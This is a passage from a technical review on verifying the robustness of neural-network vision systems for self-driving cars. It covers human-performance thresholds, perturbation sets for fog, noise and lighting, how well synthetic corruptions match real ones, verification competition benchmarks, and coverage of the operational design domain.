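ResNet50, a widely used classifier, recognised cars in 99.53% of the original images and 99.08% of those with Gaussian noise. The gap is 0.45 points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, the gap plus 1.645 standard deviations must be zero or less. With that standard deviation, the network would have needed to be a full point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones, which would take an impossible 100.5% accuracy on the noisy images. Passing therefore takes evidence that accuracy improves with noise, although the requirement is only that it not fall. Even with a very large sample,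 a network that did equally well on both would pass only one time in 20.

A stated allowance would fix this. If the requirement permitted a loss of two points, ResNet50 would meet it for noise, but the CIFAR-10 network that lost the most on contrast, eight points, would still fail. For brightness, the ImageNet models were close to the human standard, losing between 0.12 and 0.39 points, while the CIFAR-10 models lost between 1.8 and 3.7.

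Testing for consistent answers revealed a weakness that ordinary benchmarks miss. Of seven CIFAR-10 networks tested on compressed images, one ranked second for accuracy on the standard benchmark and second on the accuracy requirement, but last for keeping its answers unchanged.

### Later experiments

The same group later ran a much larger study. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 transformations on 7,718 participants, who chose among 16 categories. Instead of using a threshold, the researchers compared the accuracy of people and networks over the whole scale from 0 to 1. None of the 21 networks matched people throughout, and the gap was widest for blur. Fine-tuning ResNet50 on about 12,000 images raised its score for glass blur from 0.57 to 0.77, where 1 means at least as accurate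 as people at every strength.

Four kinds of noise affected people so similarly that one set of human data could be used for all four, and the same was true of five kinds of blur. This would reduce the work of writing requirements. Motion blur was not among the five, although the 2022 selection had used defocus blur to represent it.

The early experiments covered only classification. In *DecompoVision*, Hu, Marsso and colleagues (2023) extended the method to object detection by splitting the task into finding an object and naming it. They proved that a network that meets both partial requirements also meets the requirement for the whole task. Two person detectors had the same overall score, 0.39, but one was better at finding people and the other at naming what it had found. The human data for this extension cover only frost and brightness, and the group lists verification as future work.

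Other groups have used the idea without repeating the car experiment, so the limits of 0.87 for brightness and 0.48 for colour jitter rest on one group's data. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) grades 65 kinds and strengths of distortion by how far human accuracy falls, without an image-quality formula. Accuracy changed significantly in 58 of them. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, 20 people per condition watched blurred or noisy images gradually become clearer, and the threshold was the point at which they named the object correctly. This threshold marks the strongest distortion at which people can still recognise the object, whereas their accuracy starts to fall at weaker distortions.

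### One photograph, four ranges

An engineer can get a parameter range from human performance, a limit in the ODD, or the sensor's data sheet, or by extending the range in the verifier until the proof fails. The table applies all four methods to the brightness of one photograph of a car, taken at 10,000 lux on an overcast day, with pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The ODD and data sheet figures are invented for illustration.

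| Source | Range | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | Add up to 0.87 to every pixel | Whether the camera ever delivers such an image |
| ODD limit of 1,000 lux | Multiply every pixel by 0.73 to 1 | How the camera adjusts its exposure |
| Sensor data sheet | Multiply every pixel by 0.85 to 1.17 | How much light there is on the road |
| Verifier | Change the lightness by up to 0.33 | Whether this is enough |

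**Human performance.** Adding the same amount to every pixel of a grey image does not change the differences between neighbouring pixels, so Δv stays at 0 until pixels reach white and lose their detail. If detail is spread evenly over the brightness scale, adding 0.87 turns 87% of the pixels white, which is the human limit. The range depends on the photograph: the image reaches the limit at 0.44 if all its pixel values lie between 0.5 and 1, and at 0.94 if they lie between 0 and 0.5. The software's brightness setting runs from 0 to 1 and can only brighten the image, so this range does not cover dusk.

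An ODD's minimum visibility converts almost directly into a fog density, but a minimum illuminance of 1,000 lux does not determine pixel values, because the camera can compensate with a longer exposure. The engineer therefore also needs the camera's exposure limits. For example, if the original photograph was taken at 10,000 lux, the scene at the ODD limit has a tenth of the light. If the camera can lengthen its exposure fivefold, it records half as much light as before, and a typical gamma curve reduces each pixel value to 0.73 of the original.

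Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, list conditions from the ODD of a driverless regional train, such as adverse lighting, and require the track detector to reach a minimum score on images of each. Experts set this minimum according to the condition's likelihood and severity, which human thresholds do not take into account. The team suggests altering brightness and contrast to imitate lighting, but gives no limits for the changes.

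**Data sheet.** If the manufacturer guarantees that automatic exposure stays within a factor of 1.4 of the ideal amount of light, pixel values on the same storage curve vary between 0.85 and 1.17 times their normal level. Data sheets are the best source for faults in the camera itself. For the wildfire detector, for example, the manufacturer supplied the lens function.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 ways in which a car camera can degrade, including low illumination and a saturated sensor. It describes each with named states, such as "normal" and "high", instead of measurements. The danger is that a requirement can become true by definition. In the paper's example of a scratched lens, "low" means a scratch that the network tolerates and "high" means one that impairs detection,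 so the network necessarily meets a requirement to work with every "low" scratch.

The verifier figure in the table is the average lightness change that Mohapatra and colleagues certified for their traffic-sign network. It describes what that network can do but not whether that is enough, so it becomes useful once there is a requirement to compare it with.

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) works backwards, using the conditions under which a perception system breaks down to set the limits of its ODD. This is sound if the car can recognise that it has left the ODD and the operator accepts that it will stop when it does, but not if the ODD stays the same and only the verified range shrinks.

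For most conditions, engineers should take the range from the ODD and use the data sheet to convert it into pixel values, because together they describe what the camera will record. An engineer who relied on human performance alone would reject a network for failing on washed-out images that a working camera never produces. Human performance is more useful as a check on the ODD. If the ODD permits conditions in which people can no longer see, the system needs another sensor or a smaller ODD.

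### Whether human eyes are the right standard

Hu and colleagues propose human performance as a minimum, but a safety requirement is sometimes stricter. Shahbeigi and colleagues give the example of a car that must detect pedestrians on or near a crossing 50 metres ahead. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop within 50 metres from speeds up to about 83 km/h. If fog hides a pedestrian from a person at 50 metres, the network can miss the pedestrian and still meet the human standard, but a car travelling at 83 km/h cannot stop in time. It must either see better than a person or drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see.

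The experiments probably also understate what people can see. Participants looked at a photograph on a screen for 200 milliseconds, while a driver looks at the real road for several seconds. The Decoder describes a study by Mayo, Cummings, Lin and colleagues that measured an image's difficulty by how long people needed to view it to recognise the object, from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds. A requirement based on a 200-millisecond view therefore allows a network to fail on some images that a driver would read correctly.

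Networks have caught up with people on some tasks. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 19 people and 58 vision models on the same six kinds of image distortion. The people saw each image for 2.5 seconds in a dark laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best people. The distortions were deliberately artificial, such as mosaics and stickers, so this is not evidence about roads. But Shen and colleagues also found three networks that were more accurate than people under Gaussian noise once Δv passed 0.85, so a human threshold would be too easy for such conditions.

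A harder problem is that networks react to differences people do not notice. In Shen and colleagues' study, the networks did better under strong uniform noise than under strong Gaussian noise, although people did equally well with both. In the 2020 paper, Gaussian noise with a variance of only 0.001 made the object detector YOLO v4 label a sign as a traffic light. Hu and colleagues' rule correctly counts this as a failure. But their test draws images at random from one version of each condition, chosen because it matches a hazard in the checklist, so a network could pass on that version and fail on another that looks the same to a person.

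## Do the sets contain what the condition really produces

A range taken from the ODD and the data sheet limits how strong a condition may become, but the images in the set may still differ from those the camera records at that strength. If the set misses the real images, the verifier may complete a proof that does not apply to them. If the set contains many images that no camera could record, the verifier will probably find a counterexample among them, and the engineer will get no proof.

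Missing images are the more dangerous error because they can't be detected from the verifier's output. Surplus images take extra time and may lead an engineer to reject a sound network, but a proof that succeeds despite them still holds for the real images. The usual fix for missing images is to let every pixel vary a little more, which adds surplus ones.

### How close is close enough

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, define what it means for a single synthetic image to be close to a real one. Given a description of a scene, such as a car ahead in the rain, they look for a real image of that scene close to the synthetic one. They measure closeness in pixels, in the features of the network's inner layers, or in the network's output. A looser version, safety-aware fidelity, requires only that the network make the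 same safety-relevant mistakes on both images. For example, it doesn't matter if a simulator draws a pedestrian 200 metres away badly when the car is moving slowly, because that pedestrian poses no danger.

These definitions require each synthetic image to have a real counterpart, which helps detect images the condition doesn't produce. A proof instead depends on each real image having a counterpart in the set. Wong and Kolter's necessary subset property for learned sets has this form.

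Cheng and colleagues also prove a short lemma. Suppose a network's output changes by at most some tolerance when the image changes by less than a certain radius. If the real image lies within that radius of the synthetic one, the two outputs differ by at most that tolerance. The accuracy an image model needs therefore depends on the network. For the small networks that Paterson and colleagues compared, the radius on one image was 0.002 per pixel, and a weather model is unlikely to match a photograph that closely.

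Engineers therefore need a third test, which is to run the network on the modelled image and the real one and compare the outputs. Many pixel differences don't change the output, so a perturbation model can pass without matching the photograph closely. The result holds only for the network tested, so engineers have to repeat the test after every retraining.

An experiment by Cheng and colleagues shows that the answer depends on the network. They restyled 90 street photographs to look like pictures from the CARLA simulator and counted how often an object detector found a nearby object in one version but not in the other. They then adjusted the contrast, brightness and sharpness of the restyled pictures to reduce these disagreements. One detector had the fewest disagreements when the contrast was 20% higher, and another when it was 20% lower. The best settings gave 12% to 19% fewer disagreements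 than the worst, depending on the detector, so most of the disagreements remained.

### Fitting a model to a pair of photographs

An engineer can measure containment with pairs of photographs.

1. Photograph a scene in clear conditions, and again from the same position in the adverse condition. Record the strength of the condition with an instrument, such as a visibility meter for fog.
2. Build the perturbation set from the clear photograph.
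3. Search the parameter range for the modelled image closest to the adverse photograph. With one parameter, this means trying a few thousand values.
4. Record the remaining difference in each pixel, and compare the fitted strength with the measured one.
5. Run the network on both images and check whether the difference changes the output enough to matter.

In an example with invented numbers, a two-pixel network outputs x₁ − x₂, which must stay above 0.1. Both pixels show surfaces 20 metres away, with clear values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the ODD permits fog down to a visibility of 100 metres. If the fog has a brightness of 0.85, Koschmieder's law gives pixel values of 0.71 and 0.60 at that limit. The output is then 0.11, and it is higher in thinner fog, so the verifier proves the requirement.

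Suppose a real photograph at the limit has pixel values 0.70 and 0.62. The closest image in the set differs from it by less than 0.02 in each pixel, which few people would notice, but the network's output on the photograph is 0.08, which breaks the requirement. The closest modelled image meets the requirement by only 0.01, so by the lemma the network tolerates a change of about 0.005 in each pixel, and the photograph is more than three times as far away. If the engineer adds an error term of 0.02 to every pixel, the set contains the photograph, the lowest output drops to 0.07, and the proof correctly fails.

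A formula can also fit a photograph closely while giving the wrong fog strength. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) estimates the brightness of real daytime fog from more than 2,000 photographs. The average was about 0.64 in the Seeing Through Fog collection and about 0.85 in the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences (ACDC). Suppose the photograph shows fog of brightness 0.64 at a visibility of 75 metres, while the engineer's formula assumes 0.85. The photograph's two values are 0.62 and 0.53. The formula's best fit, 0.66 and 0.51, is close to these values but corresponds to a visibility of 213 metres instead of 75.

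With an ODD limit of 200 metres, the engineer would conclude that this fog is inside the domain and that the output is a safe 0.15. In fact, the fog is far outside the domain and the output is 0.09. The engineer would discover the mistake by checking the visibility meter, and would avoid it by making the fog's brightness a second parameter.

### The shortage of pairs

Few datasets contain image pairs good enough for this test. ACDC's clear and bad-weather images come from separate drives, so an engineer cannot tell how much of the remaining difference comes from the fog. A camera fixed to a gantry would avoid most of this problem.

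*S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares real recordings of snow, fog, strong light and night, collected over about 700 km of driving around Beijing, with simulated versions from four software toolkits. The software altered separate clear-weather recordings, so the real and simulated recordings are not paired. The collection is more useful for identifying effects that the simulations omit, such as ice and water drops on the lens, snow on parked cars, and the mist that blurs the picture when a cold lens meets warm air. Changing the strength of a snow formula cannot reproduce that mist.

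Rain facilities let engineers photograph the same scene before and after turning on the sprinklers, but the artificial rain needs checking too. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, cite measurements at the CARISSMA test site, where a setting of 50 mm per hour produced an average of 31.2. At a second facility, a setting of 175 mm per hour produced about 139. The rain also varied from point to point within their own test area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres.

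They therefore compare the sizes and speeds of artificial raindrops with about 10,000 samples of real rain, and check whether a sensor responds to artificial rain as it does to real rain. The sensor comparison is the third test applied to water instead of software. They used lidar, a laser scanner, so it provides no evidence about cameras.

### Whether synthetic results carry over

Without pairs, researchers have mostly asked a weaker question, whether networks that cope well with synthetic changes also cope well with natural ones.

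*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions. More accurate networks tend to do better on every test, so the researchers measured effective robustness, the accuracy on changed images beyond what a network's ordinary accuracy predicts. Effective robustness to synthetic corruptions, such as noise, blur and artificial fog, correlated only 0.24 with effective robustness on a newly collected version of the standard test photographs. For norm-ball attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

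These figures are weak evidence about weather, because the new photographs differ from the old in ways nobody had specified. In one exception, networks trained against norm-ball attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness to the small changes between neighbouring video frames. But that training had lowered their accuracy so much that they still did worse on those frames than comparable ordinary networks.

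In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) proposed an explanation, that training on altered images helps against corruptions that resemble the alterations. They built ten new corruptions that were unlike the usual benchmark's but equally hard for an ordinary network. Every specially trained network they compared had a higher error rate on the new corruptions than on the usual ones, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. Training with patches of noise cut the error rate from 58.1% to 49.3% on the old benchmark, but only from 57.7% to 56.6% on the new one.

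To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 random training alterations, found the one closest to the average corruption, and recorded the distance between the two in a network's last hidden layer. This is similar to the search for the closest modelled image in the containment test. The distance predicted the error rate well for 12 of 15 corruptions, though not for brightness. They did not test real corruptions, but they suggest that resemblance also determines whether results on synthetic corruptions carry over to real ones.

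*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tests this with networks that label every pixel of a street scene. It compares their scores on artificially corrupted photographs with their scores on ACDC. The table gives the correlations across networks.

| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
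| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average, and *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark, reaches the same conclusion from the same kind of comparison. Reliability on average may be enough for choosing between networks, but a proof concerns one condition at a time, and the correlations for fog and night are poor. The result for night is unsurprising, because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

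Even the high correlations do not show that the sets contain what the condition really produces. Artificial frost predicts performance in real fog almost twice as well as artificial fog does, although it is only a picture of frost laid over the photograph. Taori and colleagues recommend separating robustness from general quality, but these scores do not, so networks that are better in clear weather may simply be better at everything. Two tests can also rank networks identically even if every network loses 5 points on one and 30 on the other.

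The study used a single strength for each corruption. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that increases image changes gradually, found that networks rank differently at different strengths, including for a standard contrast change at seven levels. A correlation at medium strength may therefore not hold at the strengths that matter for an ODD.

### Training on synthetic fog

Mohamed and Huang ran a more demanding test. Their software adds fog to clear photographs with Koschmieder's law, using a network that estimates depth at every pixel from the photograph alone. They trained object detectors on 270,000 driving pictures, either left clear, given fog with a visibility of 150 metres, or given fog with a visibility between 50 and 300 metres. They tested the detectors on 1,140 real foggy pictures from the Seeing Through Fog dataset.

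On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector trained on clear pictures scored 0.065, the one trained on uniform fog 0.063, and the one trained on varied fog 0.059, so synthetic fog did not help. This does not prove that the formula is wrong. All three scores are very low. A detector trained on real foggy pictures from the same collection reached 0.255 on the part held back for testing, but much of the gap probably comes from different cameras and roads. Still, some gain would be likely if the synthetic fog had captured most of what real fog does to a detector.

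They also asked 22 people to compare their fog with that of an older method, and people found the new fog more realistic in 93% of 440 choices. Yet detectors trained on the older fog and then on real fog did slightly better than those trained first on the new fog (0.279 against 0.272), though the difference was not significant. Human judgments of realism are therefore a poor substitute for the third test, as the fog formula that Ghalan and colleagues abandoned also suggests.

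Rendered fog has the same unresolved problem. *FogDrive* (2026) presents a dataset of fog rendered in CARLA at three calibrated densities, and recommends checking any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog. A proof over fog rendered in CARLA needs the same check.

### Sensor noise

The driving comparisons leave out sensor noise, although it ought to be the easiest condition to test. The 15 corruptions that Agnihotri and colleagues used include three kinds of noise, but the real pictures in ACDC are grouped into fog, rain, snow and night, with no category for noise. Dark pictures contain a lot of noise, but it is mixed with everything else that changes after sunset.

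An engineer can test a proposed box with only a camera and a tripod. They photograph a motionless scene many times under constant light, average the frames to get a nearly noise-free anchor, and count how many frames fall inside the box. If all of 2,995 frames do, then with 95% confidence the box contains at least 99.9% of frames taken under those conditions. Capturing that many frames at 30 per second takes about 100 seconds. The test does not require the noise to follow a bell curve or neighbouring pixels to have independent errors, two assumptions that weaken the calculated limits.

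It would also show that a box around an ordinary photograph has to be wider than one around a noise-free picture, because the photograph is itself noisy and the difference between two noisy frames has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of one frame. To contain 99.9% of the 200 × 66 colour images, the box would have to extend to about 7.9 single-frame standard deviations rather than 5.6.

### Error bounds on a renderer

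Abstract rendering gives no limit on how far a rendered picture is from a photograph. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can supply one from held-out examples. If an engineer measures the error on nine held-out pictures, the error on a tenth picture drawn in the same way has at most a one in ten chance of exceeding the largest of the nine.

Two studies from autumn 2026 apply this to Gaussian splatting. *QuantileGS* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attaches error estimates to each blob, uses them to draw a map of expected errors for any new view, and then corrects the map with held-out photographs. The correction raised the share of pixels whose error was within the limit from 69.6% to 89.6% on one collection of scenes, against a target of 90%, and from 80.1% to 92.1% on another.

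These percentages pool the pixels of all pictures, and errors tend to be concentrated in a few views. *View-Structured Conformal Prediction for 3D Gaussian Splatting* (Chu, Pan and Shi, 2026) requires a 90% chance that at least 90% of the pixels in a new view lie within its limits. Calibrating on pooled pixels put 89.9% of the pixels within the limits, but only 61.4% of the views met the requirement. Calibrating on whole views raised that share to about 92%.

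An engineer could formally add either kind of error limit to a perturbation set by widening each pixel's interval from abstract rendering by the limit for that pixel. Xu and colleagues render their error map with the same blending weights as the picture, so the method that bounds the picture could probably bound the map too. But the resulting proof would be much weaker than it looks.

A view can meet the requirement with 10% of its pixels outside the limits. In a picture of 160 × 160 pixels, a verifier would then have to allow for 2,560 pixels having any value. An engineer could require every pixel to be within the limits, but then the worst pixels of the held-out views would set the width of the limits for the whole picture.

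The guarantee applies to a view drawn at random, while a verifier covers every camera position in the range. If the network passes on all the widened sets and the limits cover every pixel, the result is a statistical certificate that the requirement holds for a new photograph with a probability of at least 90%. Reaching 99.9% takes at least 999 held-out photographs per scene.

On the second collection, Xu and colleagues' limit on the error averaged 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1. It applies to the mean error over the three colour channels, so the error in a single channel could be up to three times the limit. Few networks withstand independent changes of that size in every pixel. The held-out photographs also come from the same recording as the rest of the scene, so the limits cover errors in rebuilding the scene but not errors in any fog that a program adds to it.

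The engineer can avoid widening the set by bounding how much the network's output differs between a photograph and its modelled image. To find the bound, the engineer runs the network on 999 held-out photographs and the modelled image for each, and takes the largest difference in output. For a new photograph drawn in the same way, the difference will be no larger than this bound with a probability of at least 99.9%. If the engineer tightens the requirement by the bound before running the proof, a successful proof also covers the new photograph with at least that probability. This turns the third test into a guarantee and adds only one number, but it needs photographs of the condition paired with models of the same scenes.

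### What each approach can check

| Approach | What engineers can already check | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Whether the bounds contain every image the formula gives | The distance to real photographs of the condition |
| Learned set | The distance from held-out images to the closest generated one | Real weather pairs, and the effect of the distance on the output |
| Renderer | Whether the bounds contain every rendered image, and the error on clear photographs | The error of rendered weather |
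| Requirement first | Whether people can still do the task at a given strength | Whether the software's version of a hazard resembles the real one |

Learned sets have the best evidence so far, because their makers need held-out images anyway. Wong and Kolter's lighting experiment measured the distance between the learned set and real photographs, but not whether the remaining difference changed the output of a network under test. Formulas and renderers offer stronger guarantees about their own images, but almost no published work measures those images against photographs of the condition. An engineer who starts from the requirement must still choose an image model, and the resulting set is only as realistic as that model.

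None of the four approaches has yet measured how often a real photograph of an operating condition falls inside a verified set, or close enough that the network's output stays within its safety margin. A fixed camera and a visibility meter would be enough to start measuring this for fog on one stretch of road. If the outputs agreed to within the margin on all of 299 randomly chosen pairs, an engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that they would differ by more than the margin for fewer than 1% of such photographs.

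## Do the sets cover what the hazard analysis identified

A fog set that passed every test of realism would still leave rain, snow and a dirty lens unverified. For the sets described so far, researchers mostly chose conditions that suited their methods. The table instead starts from thirteen conditions that a road camera encounters and gives the most suitable published set for each, with "None found" marking a gap.

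| Condition | Best published set | Certificate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightness | Mohapatra and colleagues' added layer | Deterministic | The engineer knows how the camera adjusts its exposure |
| Local shadow | Henriksen and Lomuscio's bias fields | Deterministic | The shadow has no sharp edge |
| Glare | Ghalan and colleagues' blend of a clear and a low-sun frame | Deterministic | Partial glare looks like a blend |
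| Night with headlights | The same blend with a night frame; none found for oncoming headlights | Deterministic | Dusk looks like a blend |
| Fog | The same blend with a fog frame | Deterministic | Thin fog looks like a blend |
| Rain streaks | Yuan and colleagues' generator | Deterministic | The generator can draw any rain that occurs |
| Snow | Wong and Kolter's learned set | None found that reaches the snow | Snow added by software looks like real snow |
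| Lens dirt or droplets | None found | None found | – |
| Sensor noise | A box around every pixel value | Deterministic, or statistical by sampling | The engineer knows how the noise varies |
| Motion blur | Brückner and Lomuscio's kernels | Deterministic | The whole picture blurs alike |
| Camera pose | Durand and colleagues' homographies | Deterministic | The scene is flat, or the camera only rotates |
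| Occlusion | Mohapatra and colleagues' square patches | Deterministic, by trying every position | The obstruction is a small square |
| Wet-road reflection | None found | None found | – |

Two rows are empty, and several others suggest better coverage than the sets provide. The glare entry is one of these, because one of Ghalan and colleagues' two roads was entirely in shade when the sun was low.

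The gap for lens dirt is surprising, since dirt that blocks light is one of the easier conditions to model. A smudge stays in the same place in every picture, so an engineer could photograph a white wall, measure the share of light lost at each pixel, and reuse the formula for a shadow with a known outline. Dirt differs from lens to lens, though, so the proof would hold for only one pattern. Droplets are harder because each one acts as a small lens and shows a distorted view of the scene. Reflections on a wet road are also hard to model because the light source, such as a street lamp, may be above the top edge of the anchor image.

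The table also combines results for different networks, including a traffic-sign classifier, several CIFAR-10 classifiers and a steering network. An engineer approving one network would have to redo nearly all of this work on it.

Thirteen is also the wrong total for measuring coverage, because the online hazard checklist that Hu and colleagues cut to eight transformations has 1,470 entries. Filling eleven of the thirteen rows therefore does not mean covering 85% of the hazards.

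### What the verification competition measures

Many developers tune their verifiers to the benchmarks of the annual competition, so the benchmarks are a fair guide to which sets the tools are getting better at. Researchers propose the benchmarks, each a group of related queries, and the participating teams vote on which ones enter the main track. The table sorts the benchmarks by what may vary in the input. It covers those listed by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and by Ladner and colleagues for 2026.

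| What varies | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Image pixels, independently (norm ball) | 7 | 8 |
| The inputs of an image generator | 3 | 3 |
| Camera position, converted to limits on each pixel | 1 | 1 |
| A mixture taken from older benchmarks | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear, with no description in the 2026 report | 2 | 3 |
| Not a camera task | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 25 | 30 |

In 2026, the norm-ball benchmarks contained 975 queries, the generator benchmarks 153, and the camera benchmark 100. The generators vary the distance to a car ahead, the position of a taxiing aircraft, and the slant of a handwritten digit. No generator has weather or lighting as a named input. The only lighting condition in the described benchmarks is a bias field, which appears among the older queries in the mixture.

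Only one of the five benchmarks new in 2026 is clearly a vision task, and its perturbation set is another norm ball. The benchmark consists of 60 queries on small photographs, chosen for their difficulty.

The traffic-sign benchmark illustrates the mismatch. Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan, who proposed it, note that shade, faded colours, lighting and changes of perspective make signs hard to read. But their 45 queries let every pixel in at most nine photographs vary independently by one of five amounts.

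The camera benchmark, MetaRoom, does start from a physical movement. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues projected a dense 3D scan of indoor scenes into a moving camera and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier receives only these intervals, so the set becomes a small box, like the square in the two-pixel example. The movements are correspondingly tiny, for example 0.01 mm of translation or 0.00025 degrees of rotation either way. Covering yaw from 0 to 5 degrees in pieces of that size would take 10,000 queries per anchor image.

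Network size does not explain the missing conditions. The norm-ball networks range from vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters to an ImageNet classifier with 138 million, though that classifier has only 18 queries, and in some of them only one pixel varies. Networks joined to generators have between 203,000 and 68 million parameters, and the MetaRoom networks have between 466,000 and 7.4 million. Most of these networks are larger than NVIDIA's steering network, which has 250,000 parameters. The teams had to attempt networks of these sizes, but the tools did not verify all of them.

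This is partly a matter of convenience, because a norm ball needs only an image and a number, while a named condition needs an image model built into the network file. The older query format could not express sines and cosines, so a team working on power grids put them inside its network. VNN-LIB 2.0 allows nonlinear operations, which removes some of the inconvenience. Researchers have also done more than the competition shows, since most of the sets in the table of conditions come from papers outside it.

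### One photograph at a time

Even if every row of the table were filled, each certificate would belong to one anchor image, so a scene that nobody photographed would have no certificate. According to cersyve, a 2026 benchmark on control systems, most existing benchmarks check only small regions around data samples or part of the state space.

Ghalan and colleagues' 133 anchors show how thin this coverage is. At the car's speed, a camera taking 30 pictures a second would record about 47 frames between one anchor and the next. Those frames show the same road, so a network that passes at both anchors will usually handle them too, but the proof does not cover them or the same stretch of road with a parked van or a cyclist on it.

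An engineer can extend the result to other scenes by drawing the anchor photographs at random from the operating domain. If a verifier proves the property for all of 2,995 such photographs, then with 95% confidence it would fail to do so for fewer than 0.1% of photographs drawn the same way. The guarantee is statistical across scenes, but each proof covers every fog level in its range, which is an improvement over testing.

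This approach assumes that the drives represent the domain, an assumption that formal proof was supposed to avoid. Very low failure rates are also impractical to demonstrate. Showing a rate below one in ten million takes about 30 million anchors, which means collecting that many photographs and computing for nearly a year at one second each.

Yang and Rinard's modelled road and Katz and colleagues' generator need no anchors, but their coverage depends on whether each model includes everything on the real road, and Yang and Rinard's has no cars.

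### Conditions that occur together

Most of the sets in the table vary one condition, but a November commute can combine low sun, a wet road and a dirty windscreen. Separate proofs for each condition do not prove that the network meets its requirement when the conditions occur together. In the two-pixel example, the network outputs 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the output must stay above 0.1. Uniform haze of strength 0.3 reduces the output to 0.14, which passes. Noise of up to 0.04 on each pixel reduces it to 0.12 at worst, which also passes. Haze and noise together can reduce it to 0.06, which fails.

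If an engineer keeps only eight conditions and checks ten strengths of each, there are 10⁸ combinations per anchor image. At one second per query, checking them all would take just over three years for one anchor and more than 400 years for 133.

Software testers often check only pairs of conditions to reduce the number of tests. Eight conditions form 28 pairs with 100 combinations each, so covering every pair takes 2,800 queries, or 47 minutes. Triples need 56,000 queries, or about 16 hours, which is still feasible for a few anchors. Testing pairs or triples is enough if failures come from two or three conditions acting together, but nobody has established that for driving networks in bad weather.

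Verifiers also have the advantage of accepting ranges, so one query can let all eight strengths vary at once and cover every value, including those between the ten levels. Physics limits the number of orders to consider, since fog acts on the light before it enters the lens and most noise arises afterward.

But apart from simple pairs such as the blur and noise that Duong and colleagues combined, most combinations multiply variables together, which loosens the bounds. The usual remedy is to split the ranges. Ghalan and colleagues split one range into 16 pieces, and doing the same for eight ranges gives about 4.3 billion combinations, which is worse than the enumeration it was meant to replace. Proofs for two or three simultaneous conditions are realistic today, but a proof for eight is realistic only if the bounds are tight enough without much splitting.

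### Dimensions that nobody listed

An engineer can only combine the conditions on the list, and the list may be incomplete. In *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, Koopman and Fratrik (2019) list the factors they had found relevant to validating self-driving cars, including fault handling and the vehicle's own manoeuvres. They consider any such list unlikely to be complete. Koopman adds that restricting a car to a mapped area is far from enough to make the problem tractable.

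The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* gives a similar list of what an ODD should describe. The list includes weather and terrain, but also traffic laws and social norms, differences between countries, how recent the map data are, and rare elements such as toll booths and police traffic stops.

Several of these entries cannot be expressed as perturbation sets. A perturbation set contains changes to how a scene looks that leave the correct output the same or change it in a known way. When a police officer waves cars through a red light, the image changes very little, but the car should go instead of stopping. No range of brightness or fog covers that case, so it needs a new scene with its own requirement.

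The argument is strong against anyone who claims to have verified an entire ODD, but it is a weaker reason not to verify, because test drives and simulations have the same blind spots. Koopman and Fratrik offer their list as the start of a public master list, so that developers at least do not miss problems that others already know about.

A longer list is harder to test. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that a cautious, very detailed description of the operating domain demands an impractical number of test samples, and that researchers have not settled how much detail is needed. They also regard the overall robustness of an AI system as generally impractical to measure. Robustness can be measured under specific, well-defined conditions. Verification needs such conditions, so its results cover only part of a system's overall robustness.

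### Dividing the domain into cells

One reply to the sceptics is to divide the listed domain into small cells and account for every one. EASA expects aviation developers to show that their test data cover the whole ODD of a machine-learning component, but does not specify how. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), proposes a procedure.

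1. Merge parameters that describe similar things, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation.
2. Find out which of the remaining parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or only from data.
3. Use these dependencies to remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot cause harm.
4. Cut each parameter into intervals, finer where an error would matter more.
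5. Check whether at least one executed test falls into every remaining cell, and turn the empty cells into new tests.

They reasonably prefer cells to simpler geometric measures. One alternative draws the smallest convex shape around all the test points, but that shape ignores gaps in its interior. Another measures the volume of spheres around each point, but its result depends on the chosen radius and can exceed 100%.

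The team tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five inputs: the height difference between the aircraft, the climb rate of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 intervals respectively gives 55,296,000 cells. The team then fixed the other aircraft's climb rate and ignored the previous advice, which left 192,000 cells.

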